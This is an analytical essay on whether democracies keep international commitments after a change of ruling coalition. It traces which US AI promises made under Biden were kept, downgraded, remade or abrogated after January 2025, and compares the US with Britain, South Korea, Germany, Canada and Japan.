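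Persuading a voter to switch parties moves the margin by two votes, while getting a loyal supporter to turn out moves it by one. Suppose 10 of a party's loyal supporters might stay home. If 8 other voters are willing to switch, persuading them can add up to 16 votes to the party's margin, compared with up to 10 from turning out loyal supporters. If only 2 are willing to switch, persuasion can add at most 4, and the party does better by mobilizing its own supporters.

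Polarization makes threats less credible because a threat is more convincing when the opposition supports it. Both parties largely backed Biden's first response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but that agreement broke down over the following six to twelve months. Polarization also makes commitments less reliable, because leaders who need the opposition's consent have to choose their promises carefully and cannot easily go back on them. If members of the president's party in Congress support whatever the president does, only the other party is left to object.

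Constraint on the executive branch then depends on which party controls Congress. After Democrats won Congress in the 2026 midterm elections, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that they would control spending but the executive branch would still direct most foreign policy.

Myrick also tested whether voters hold presidents to account. Before the 2024 election, she asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary crises with a U.S. adversary. Half imagined Kamala Harris as president and half imagined Donald Trump. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) reports that people tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. The effect was stronger among strong partisans.

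If voters judge a policy by who adopts it, a president who breaks a promise loses little support within their party, and keeping the promise would have gained them little outside it. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because it was about confronting adversaries. People may also have sensible reasons to trust one president more than another to carry out the same policy. But opinion has divided in much the same way over real events. When American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, about three-quarters of Republicans approved and three-quarters of Democrats disapproved.

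### The Iran nuclear deal

Myrick's main example is the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and the United States and other powers lifted sanctions. Opposition at home could have helped the American negotiators, by letting them tell Iran that Congress would reject a weak deal, but only if the opponents would have accepted a better one.

Many in the White House at first expected moderate Republicans to support an agreement with Iran. But with the 2016 presidential primaries approaching, Republicans had more to gain from fighting it. In March 2015, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could easily reverse any deal. The letter gave Iran a reason to offer less, since sanctions might soon return.

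Majorities in both houses of Congress voted against the Iran nuclear deal but could not stop it under the law that governed their review. Obama carried out the American side by waiving sanctions under existing laws. Trump could therefore restore them without Congress, and did so after leaving the deal in May 2018. Although the deal was not legally binding, his withdrawal was an abrogation because he restored the sanctions while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

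Another coalition change did not repair the damage. Biden took office in 2021 hoping to revive the deal, but Iran wanted a guarantee that the United States would not leave again under a later president, and he could not give one. The talks failed for other reasons too, including a more hard-line government in Iran. Still, Iran's demand is hard to reconcile with McGillivray and Smith's idea that partners start afresh with a new leader. Iran seems to have worried as much about the American political system as about Trump.

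### Why NATO membership survived

Trump criticized NATO throughout his first term as well, but the United States stayed in, partly because of the support in Congress that Mattes pointed to. In January 2019, the House voted 357 to 22 to deny him money for a withdrawal. Leaving would therefore have meant a fight with much of his own party, but whether Congress could have stopped him was never tested, because he never gave notice of withdrawal.

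In December 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without its consent, but no court has yet ruled on whether the law is constitutional. The law also covers only withdrawal, so a president could still weaken the alliance by bringing troops home or casting doubt on whether the United States would fight for its allies.

NATO and the Iran nuclear deal differ in much more than legal form, so the contrast between them is not enough to show that treaties are safer than political commitments. NATO was a seventy-year-old alliance with friends, while the nuclear deal was a new bargain with an adversary. Two other agreements help to separate the effect of legal form from that of political support.

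The Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve the 1987 treaty that scrapped American and Soviet medium-range missiles, yet Trump left it in 2019. He accused Russia of cheating, as the Obama administration had. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was a congressional-executive agreement that won only 61 votes in the Senate in 1993, too few for a treaty. Trump threatened to leave it, but farmers and companies that relied on it objected, including many in states that had voted for him. He eventually replaced it with a fairly similar agreement that both parties supported.

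The treaty ended despite its legal form, while NAFTA largely survived without the same legal protection. A commitment seems safest when ending it would hurt groups whose support the new president needs. Legal form helps mainly by giving those groups time and a place to object.

### Foreign trust in a divided United States

Polarization can damage a commitment before anyone breaks it, if partners stop believing that it will last. In *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad*, Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) surveyed about 6,000 people in the United States, Australia, Britain, India and Israel in August 2024. Respondents read about an imaginary American government in 2028. The researchers randomly varied the president's party and the party in control of Congress, and therefore whether the government was divided between parties. They also varied whether the president was moderate or very partisan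 and whether the public was highly polarized.

| Feature of the imaginary United States | Change in share favorable to its government | Change in share who think its nuclear protection reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Highly polarized public | −17.6 points | −5.3 points |
| Very partisan president | −14.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Divided government | −8.7 points | −4.0 points |

The president's party made no clear difference to either outcome. Oxford DPIR's *America’s deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds* emphasizes that the loss of trust does not depend on which party governs. A smaller survey in the United States and Britain in June 2025, after Trump's return, gave broadly similar results.

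With about 3,000 people on each side of a comparison, chance would typically move the difference by up to 1.3 points. The effects on nuclear protection are modest but too large to be due to chance. Some of the study's other results are less certain. For example, divided government lowered belief that the United States would prevent a nuclear attack on NATO by only 1.8 points.

Respondents trusted a divided government less, even though a president who faces a hostile Congress should find it harder to abandon allies. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that constraint makes a democracy trustworthy. Many respondents explained that such a government would be too slow or too weak in a crisis, so constraint may also make it harder to fulfill alliance commitments.

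Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, reminded some of 2,000 British adults about American polarization. The reminder hurt their view of the long-term relationship with the United States more than their confidence in immediate security, so even among the public, the damage may take time to appear. But these respondents were reacting to a description that drew their attention to polarization, and ordinary people do not decide how far their governments rely on the United States. Officials may have known about American polarization for years and already allowed for it.

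### Where the parties still agree

American foreign policy remains less polarized than that of many other democracies. Myrick cites South Korea, Taiwan and Israel, where security is much more central to party competition. Both parties in Congress still tend to support defense spending, sanctions on hostile governments, human rights campaigns abroad, and investment in economic and technological competition with rival powers.

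Partisan conflict has spread to immigration, climate, tariffs and the war in Gaza, and more generally to how much the United States should work through international institutions. A promise about AI could fall on either side of this divide, depending on whether politicians treat it as a matter of technological competition or global governance.

Agreement between political parties protects a policy, whether or not that policy is a promise to other states. Obama blocked the reappointment of a judge to the WTO's appeals body in 2016, Trump blocked every appointment until the body could no longer hear cases, and Biden continued to block appointments. The policy stayed steady through two coalition changes, but it weakened a system that the United States had promised to use.

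South Korea also suggests that a country can keep its main commitments despite polarization over foreign policy, since its conservative and liberal presidents have all kept the American alliance. Whether a commitment lasts seems to depend on whether the parties fight over that particular commitment, and a country's overall level of polarization is a poor guide to that.

The long-run averages also do not show how polarized democracies behave, because they combine countries and periods with very different levels of polarization. A direct test would compare coalition changes in highly polarized democracies with those in other democracies, using an interaction term like the one that separates democracies from nondemocracies. Myrick's cross-country comparisons are descriptive, and she uses several kinds of evidence because none could settle the question alone.

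## United States AI commitments after January 2025: what fell and what survived

Donald Trump's return to office on January 20, 2025 changed the leader's supporting coalition in a highly polarized democracy. By then the United States had made at least eight promises about AI to other governments. The inventory has to start with the promises in place that day, because looking only at those he later dropped would overstate his administration's tendency to drop inherited promises.

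| Commitment | Date | Legal form | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | November 2023 | Political commitment | The president |
| Political declaration on military AI | November 2023 | Political commitment | The president |
| Agreement with Britain to test AI models together | April 2024 | Nonbinding memorandum | The secretary of commerce |
| Seoul ministerial statement on severe risks | May 2024 | Political commitment | The president |
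| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Treaty, signed but not ratified | The president, by giving notice that the country will not join |
| Promise to create a UN scientific panel on AI | September 2024 | Political commitment in a General Assembly resolution | The president |
| International network of AI safety institutes | November 2024 | Political commitment | The secretary of commerce |
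| Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Political commitment | The president |

These eight commitments are promises about what the US government itself would do, so they exclude the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, which asks companies to act. Ending any of the eight required no vote in Congress.

The new administration could keep an inherited promise, downgrade it, abrogate it, or remake it (replace it with a new promise on the same subject). A promise could also lapse if the time to carry it out passed without anyone formally ending it.

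### The executive order behind the promises

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order made no promises to other governments, but it gave American officials much of what they could offer them. It required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. It also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write testing guidelines and the State and Commerce Departments to work with allies on common standards.

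Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within hours of his inauguration, along with dozens of Biden's other executive actions. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the AI order and undo whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. The White House said Biden's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and threatened the country's technological lead.

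The revocation ended the companies' duty to report, though it could not undo guidelines that NIST had already published. It broke no promise to another state, but it affected partners indirectly because American officials now had less information to share. A British official who asked about a new model's safety tests would depend on what the company had volunteered.

### The Bletchley and Seoul declarations

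In the Bletchley Declaration, the participating countries agreed to identify the risks of advanced AI together, support joint scientific research on them and keep meeting. They set no end date or procedure for leaving. The Trump administration has not formally renounced the declaration and has sent delegations to the summits that followed.

The United States has fairly clearly downgraded its participation in the scientific work. The Bletchley summit led to a regular international report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About thirty countries and organizations backed the second full edition, published in February 2026, but the United States declined to do so.

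In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which the risks from an AI model would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for discussion by the next summit, in Paris. One example would be the point at which a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The Paris summit ended in February 2025 without any common thresholds.

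This promise lapsed, but the coalition change deserves little of the blame. Trump had been in office for three weeks when the Paris summit opened. The French hosts had already shifted its emphasis from severe risks to investment, jobs and public benefit, and none of the other signatories produced agreed thresholds either.

### The refusal in Paris

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also warned governments against cooperating on AI with authoritarian regimes.

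Trump's administration broke no commitment by refusing to sign the statement, because Biden's had not signed it. Partners could still learn a good deal from the refusal about what the new government would and would not sign. A year later, at a summit in Spain on military AI, the United States again declined to sign the closing document, as did China, while 35 of the 85 countries attending accepted it.

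But the administration still endorses some declarations. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the United States joined more than 80 other countries in endorsing a statement that called for secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary projects. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible if the administration objects to international rules and institutions but has little objection to general statements.

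### The AI Safety Institute and its partners abroad

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and placed it inside NIST. Its job was to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. No law established it, so the secretary of commerce could reshape it without asking Congress.

In April 2024, the United States and Britain agreed in a memorandum that their AI safety institutes would test models together. That autumn, the institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In San Francisco that November, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of such institutes, with the United States as its first chair.

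There were early signs that the institute might not survive. Its director left in February 2025, and the American delegation to Paris did not include its technical staff. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

The center's new instructions were narrower but kept much of its earlier work. It still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with companies. Lutnick also told it to start evaluating foreign rivals' models and to resist foreign regulation of American technology. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their continuing work with the center and its British counterpart, which had found weaknesses in the companies' safeguards.

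That month, Trump also signed a technology deal with Britain that included a partnership between the two bodies, so the promise to test with Britain is best described as remade. Similar deals with Japan and South Korea followed in October. The new promise to Britain was not very secure. In December 2025, Washington suspended work on the British deal over trade disputes, three months after signing it and with the same president in office.

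The network did less well. In San Francisco, the United States had offered $3.8 million through its foreign aid agency, USAID, to help partner countries develop and use AI safely. The administration closed USAID as an independent agency on July 1, 2025, and it is unclear how much of the money arrived. The United States had helped to lead the network's first joint test of a model, but it was not among the participants named for a test of AI agents in July 2025. That December, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, and Britain took over as coordinator. The United States remained a member but no longer led the network, which makes this a downgrade.

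### The Council of Europe convention

The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. Under international law, a signatory need only avoid defeating such a treaty's purpose until it ratifies the treaty or makes clear that it will not join.

Trump had withdrawn a US treaty signature before. In 2019, he notified the United Nations that the United States would not join the Arms Trade Treaty, which the Obama administration had signed, and this freed the country from the limited duty that signing had created. The Council of Europe, however, still lists the United States as a signatory to the AI convention.

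The US signature on the AI convention has survived, although the administration had a clear opportunity to remove it. In February 2025, Trump ordered a review of the international organizations and treaties that the United States belonged to, and in January 2026 he announced that it would leave 66 organizations. Two of them work on subjects close to the convention's: the Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, and the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet.

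This commitment counts as barely kept. The United States has taken no public step toward ratification, and the Biden administration took none in its last four months either. The convention is not in force, so the signature places almost no burden on the United States, and officials may have had no reason to think about it.

### The vote against the UN panel

In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote. The compact committed governments to creating an independent scientific panel on AI, which would summarize research for all member states. The Assembly set the panel's terms in August 2025, also without a vote.

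In February 2026, the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate argued that the panel went well beyond the UN's proper role.

The administration contradicted this promise more directly than any other it inherited. The United States had agreed to help create the panel, then voted against appointing its members. This seems to be abrogation, though it had little practical effect because the panel went ahead. The commitment was also political, since General Assembly resolutions of this type do not legally bind members.

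### The declaration on military AI

The State Department launched the political declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and 58 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Among other things, they agreed to test military AI rigorously, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The Trump administration has left the declaration in place but weakened some of the capacity for the testing it calls for. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon office that oversees operational weapons testing by about half, to save money and reduce bureaucracy. A Pentagon AI strategy in January 2026 put speed first and treated slow testing and certification as obstacles.

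It is hard to say whether this breaches the declaration. The testing office covers every kind of weapon, and the armed services do much of their own testing. The declaration also lets each country decide how much testing counts as rigorous. The United States has probably downgraded its promise, but an official could argue that it still meets every term.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

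Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on November 16, 2024, two months before leaving office. Both governments publicly reported that the two presidents had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The presidents also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, without defining either word.

The nuclear sentence in the statement with Xi committed the United States to nothing new. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had already required a human to take part in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A defense law that Biden signed in December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not undermine the need for positive human action to carry out such a decision. A new president who disliked the statement would have gained very little by abandoning it.

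The statement was valuable mainly because China agreed to it, but neither side could check the other's compliance. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot detect whether an officer or a computer program assesses a warning of attack. The statement also didn't provide for inspections, define its terms or set out a procedure for complaints.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Two years later, on November 19, 2026, Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Their governments had agreed over the preceding year to hold regular talks on AI. The fullest account of what the two leaders agreed comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the next day.

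Bessent listed the agreement among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI. Bessent later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

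The differences between these three versions would matter to armed forces. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule requiring humans to take part in *any* military decision by AI could forbid such a gun if AI guided it, while a rule about *major* operations would not.

Trump's own description was different again. He told reporters at the White House on November 20 that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency. Those rules could cover military use, but they could equally be rules for commercial models.

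It is also in tension with what Trump argued in Shenzhen the day before. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his warning that regulation could hamper innovation. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that when the two governments set up their AI talks that September, Kratsios similarly insisted that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A limit on what armies may delegate to AI would not restrict American companies much, so the administration could accept one and still oppose global regulation. Jointly written safety rules would be harder to reconcile with that position.

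The Chinese account mentions no agreement on military AI and does not mention nuclear weapons in connection with AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

Xinhua reports that the two sides *agreed* to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but on AI it reports only what Xi *said* they should do. Beijing has confirmed agreements on AI before. After Trump's visit in May 2026, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's silence on military use in November is therefore unlikely to be just habit.

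Xi may have accepted a limit on military AI in conversation but preferred to describe it publicly in broader terms. Or Xi may have made a general remark about human control, Trump agreed with it, and Bessent described the exchange as more specific than it was. The Chinese wording fits either account. Bessent had a reason to present the trip as a success, but he was also closely involved in the administration's AI talks with China, so he was well placed to know what the presidents had discussed.

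Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A text published by both governments would settle most of the doubt.

### How the 2026 accounts differ from the 2024 text

| Account | Decisions covered | Role of humans | Does the other government confirm it? |
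|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments, November 2024 | Use of nuclear weapons | Control | Yes |
| Bessent, November 2026 | Either any military decision by AI or only major operations | Involvement | No |
| Trump, November 2026 | AI safety in general | Not specified | No |
| Xinhua, November 2026 | All AI | Control | Partly, since Bessent also describes a role for humans |

Bessent's version covers far more than the 2024 statement, because most military operations don't involve nuclear weapons. But it requires less. If a program selects 200 targets and an officer approves the whole list in a minute, a human was involved in the decision, yet it would be hard to call that human control, which surely requires enough time and information to reject the program's advice.

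The difference could matter for nuclear weapons too. Launching one is plainly a major military operation, so the new agreement would cover it. If the 2026 wording had replaced the 2024 wording, an officer's hurried approval might satisfy the promise, which it would not have done before. Nothing in either government's account suggests that the presidents meant to replace the earlier statement, so it probably still stands, and the presidents may have added a wider and looser promise beside it at Shenzhen.

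The 2024 statement therefore counts as kept, as far as outsiders can tell. If Bessent's account is right, Trump also extended it, which is striking because a political rival had made the promise in his last weeks in office. The extension would be even easier to abandon than the original because no agreed wording is public, so a later president could deny that Trump agreed to any particular wording.

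Bessent said that competition with China over AI would not affect the agreement. The competition continued, and AsiaOne reports that on November 16, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

### The outcomes compared

Political commitments can fade without announcement, so the table gives the latest known public step for each promise as a guide to where it stood in December 2026. The table also includes the executive order and the Paris statement, although neither was an inherited promise to other states.

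| Item | Administration's stated reason for any change | Latest known step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Burdensome rules that threatened American leadership | Trump revoked it, January 2025 | Not a promise to other states |
| Paris summit statement | Vance's warning about excessive regulation | United States refused to sign, February 2025 | Promise not made |
| Bletchley Declaration | None for the declaration itself | United States declined to back the second safety report, February 2026 | Downgraded |
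| Seoul promise on thresholds | None | Paris summit ended without thresholds, February 2025 | Lapsed |
| Testing with Britain | Censorship and regulation in the name of security | United States suspended work on the replacement deal, December 2025 | Remade, but insecurely |
| Network of institutes | None for the network itself | Britain became coordinator, December 2025 | Downgraded |
| Council of Europe convention | No change | United States remains a signatory, 2026 | Kept |
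| UN scientific panel | Beyond the UN's proper role | United States voted against appointing its members, February 2026 | Abrogated |
| Military AI declaration | Cost, bureaucracy and the need for speed | New Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Probably downgraded |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement | No change | Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Kept, perhaps extended |

The administration does not appear to have broken any legally binding promise about AI, but it inherited hardly any. The United States had signed but not ratified the only treaty on the list. Of the eight inherited promises, the administration clearly acted against one, or three if one also counts the revoked executive order and the refusal in Paris.

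Legal form does not distinguish the promises that survived from those that did not. The unratified treaty survived, but so did the Biden–Xi statement, which has no legal force. The promises that the administration downgraded had the same form as that statement. Eight cases, only one of them a treaty, could not have settled whether form matters. Even if the treaty had been the only survivor, the probability of that result if form made no difference would be one in eight, above the usual threshold of one in twenty.

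The amount of work a promise required seems a better guide to whether it survived. The two promises the administration kept required almost nothing beyond what it was already doing. Those that needed money, staff or continuing cooperation mostly shrank. The main exception is the testing of advanced models, which took money and staff but gave the administration information it wanted about American companies' models and their Chinese rivals.

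## Does coalition change explain the AI record?

The American reversals on AI began on January 20, 2025, when Trump's inauguration brought a new coalition to power, but other things changed around the same time. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivaled some of the best American ones. Other governments had different leadership changes during this period, so comparing them with the United States helps separate the effect of a new coalition from the effects of other changes.

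### Britain, South Korea and Germany

Britain had made more AI promises than most countries, because the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak had hosted the Bletchley summit. Labour kept them after it took office in July 2024. Keir Starmer's government continued to test models with the United States and support the international report on AI safety. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe convention, which the Conservatives had helped to negotiate. It shelved about £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, but those had been promised to British researchers, not to other governments, and in June 2025 it revived the largest, a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

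South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, twelve days after it suspended the conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol. The act requires developers of the largest models to manage the risks of those models. It is a domestic law, but it does some of what ministers had discussed at the Seoul summit, which Yoon co-hosted. The act took effect on schedule in January 2026 under the liberal president Lee Jae-myung, although his government postponed fines for at least a year. Lee had little reason to drop the act, since his party held the majority in the Assembly that passed it. The two coalitions largely agreed on this law despite their many other disagreements.

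Germany's most important AI rules come from the European Union's AI Act, which no German government can repeal alone. Friedrich Merz wanted lighter rules than the act imposes, and in November 2025 Germany and France called for a year's delay to its requirements for high-risk systems. This was hardly a reversal, since two years earlier, under Olaf Scholz, Germany had joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Germany is also a weak test of whether a new coalition changes AI policy, because the Social Democrats sat in both governments.

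### Canada and Japan

Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau in March 2025, supported by the same party. Canada stayed in the network of AI safety institutes and kept its signature on the Council of Europe convention, but the government's emphasis shifted. Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who wanted to focus more on the economic benefits of AI and less on regulating it. If Carney had come from another party, many observers would probably have attributed this shift to his new supporters.

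Less changed in Japan. Sanae Takaichi signed a technology deal with Trump a week after taking office in October 2025, kept Japan's signature on the convention and planned to enlarge the country's AI safety institute.

| Government | New leader | Coalition change | Inherited AI promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Trump | Yes | One abrogated, several downgraded, two kept |
| Britain, 2024 | Starmer | Yes | Kept |
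| South Korea, 2025 | Lee | Yes | Kept |
| Germany, 2025 | Merz | Yes, but doubtful | Kept, with continued pressure for lighter EU rules |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | No | Kept, with more emphasis on growth |
| Japan, 2025 | Takaichi | No | Kept |

A coalition change was not enough to produce a reversal. The three changes outside the United States fit the usual pattern for democracies, in which new supporters have little or no visible effect on most commitments. Canada, Germany and the hosts of the Paris summit also moved toward growth and away from regulation, so some of the American shift may be part of a wider trend. The coalition argument has to explain why the United States went much further than the others.

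An earlier American transition makes the question harder to answer. During his first term, Trump endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and joined the Global Partnership on AI, which several allies had founded. Joe Biden kept both commitments after the coalition change of 2021, although the country was already highly polarized. AI was not yet a party issue, and probably nobody whose support Biden needed wanted him to abandon them.

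In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it described as an obstacle to innovation. This is some of the best evidence for the coalition argument, because the party committed itself to the reversal six months before it had the power to carry it out. But the order was domestic, and the platform did not mention the Bletchley Declaration or any other AI promise to foreign governments.

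### Britain's refusal in Paris

Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, seven months after Labour took office. The refusal followed a coalition change, but the same Labour government had signed a treaty on AI five months earlier. The bigger change since then had been in Washington, where Donald Trump took office in January 2025.

The British and American objections also differed. JD Vance complained about excessive regulation, while Starmer's office said the statement was too vague about global governance and did too little to address national security. Sunak might well have objected on the same grounds as Starmer, since his own summit had concentrated on severe risks.

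Starmer's office denied that Britain was following the United States. The denial is hard to assess, because Britain was trying to avoid American tariffs and so had reason not to annoy Trump. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, almost four months before the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. British ministers may have acted on their own judgment or with Washington's reaction in mind, but a change in Labour's supporters explains neither decision.

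### The technology deal with Britain

In September 2025 Trump and Starmer signed a technology deal covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. In the AI section of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the two governments said their testing institutes would develop best practices for measuring models, study the abilities of the most advanced ones and exchange staff.

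The two governments made the deal easy to leave. It created no legal obligations and committed no money. Either side could end it by written notice, which would take effect after 180 days if the two could not agree on a date. The deal would also operate only alongside "substantive progress" on a broader trade deal from May 2025.

The Trump administration relied on much the same condition when it suspended work on the deal that December. Trump's adviser Kratsios said that work could resume only after Britain made "substantial progress" in trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* reports that the main American complaints were about Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and restrictions on food. British officials said that Washington had pushed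 for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

Coalition change cannot explain the suspension, because the same president signed the deal and suspended it, and Labour governed Britain throughout. The suspension is also hard to call an abrogation, because Britain had accepted a condition that tied the deal to trade. Nor did it necessarily stop the joint testing of AI models, since the memorandum leaves existing agreements between the two countries unaffected and their institutes had already agreed in 2024 to test models together.

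Talks resumed in February 2026, but in October Kirkwood described the revival as still partial, with the digital tax and the online safety rules unresolved (*The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, 2026). The United States had also threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes, and by August Britain was signaling that it might reconsider its own (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). Carney had already dropped a similar Canadian tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks.

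If American pressure helps shape policy in Britain and Canada, a coalition change in the United States can change policy in both countries even when their own coalitions stay the same, which makes it harder to compare governments.

Britain changed leaders again in 2026, when Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister. Days beforehand, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). On the coalition argument, a same-coalition turnover like this should have caused little concern, but the diplomats evidently thought it might worry Washington. Cooperation still grew in defense, where the two countries set up a new partnership on AI and autonomous systems that September, as Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*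 (2026) reports.

### The dialogue and incident channel with China

In Paris, Vance warned against cooperating on AI with authoritarian regimes. About a year and a half later, on September 20, 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the idea as a communication channel and nothing like a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had consistently wanted to reopen them.

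Less than a week later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Both governments confirmed this promise, unlike the later agreement on military AI that Bessent described. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that they did not make clear what would count as an incident or what they would have to tell each other. A government that did not report a serious accident could therefore probably say that it had kept its promise.

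In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Biden's officials had begun similar work with allies, and Trump was now prepared to discuss it with America's main rival.

Trump made this move in the middle of his term, with the same party and mostly the same supporters behind him. He still objected to regulation. The Straits Times reports that when he agreed to the alert system, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The alert system hardly conflicts with that position, but it is much harder to reconcile with Vance's warning.

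Trump explained the good relations in personal terms. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes him telling Xi that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. This is closer to McGillivray and Smith's view that cooperation depends on particular leaders than to the view that it depends on their supporters. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in ABC News' report that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make the stability more durable. Both may be right, since a friendship between leaders can create a channel that officials then maintain.

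### What Republican voters wanted

Republican voters supported AI rules almost as much as Democrats did, which suggests that the new coalition did not want the reversals of 2025. In a Gallup survey that spring, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development. Trump had revoked Biden's order months earlier, but most Republicans had not followed him into opposing such rules in general, as some had on the Paris climate agreement.

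The parties were just as close in their feelings about AI itself. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. But more Republicans than Democrats, 54 percent to 36 percent, trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Many Republicans therefore seem to have wanted rules and trusted Trump's government to handle them. Such voters would have neither asked him to abandon Biden's promises nor punished him for doing so.

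None of these questions was about promises to other countries. A Republican could want strict American rules and still dislike a UN panel on AI, so the surveys cannot rule out that Republicans supported the vote against the panel. But they make it unlikely that Trump was responding to broad demand for less attention to AI safety.

Republican politicians were divided as well. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, although several of Trump's technology advisers supported it. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. On this issue he seems to have sided with investors and their allies in his administration over many of his party's voters and senators.

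The coalition argument can fit this, as it can fit the influence of Cuban Americans on sanctions, but only if the investors belong to Trump's supporting coalition, and it is uncertain whether they do. If they are simply rich people with access to the president, the explanation is lobbying.

### Rival explanations

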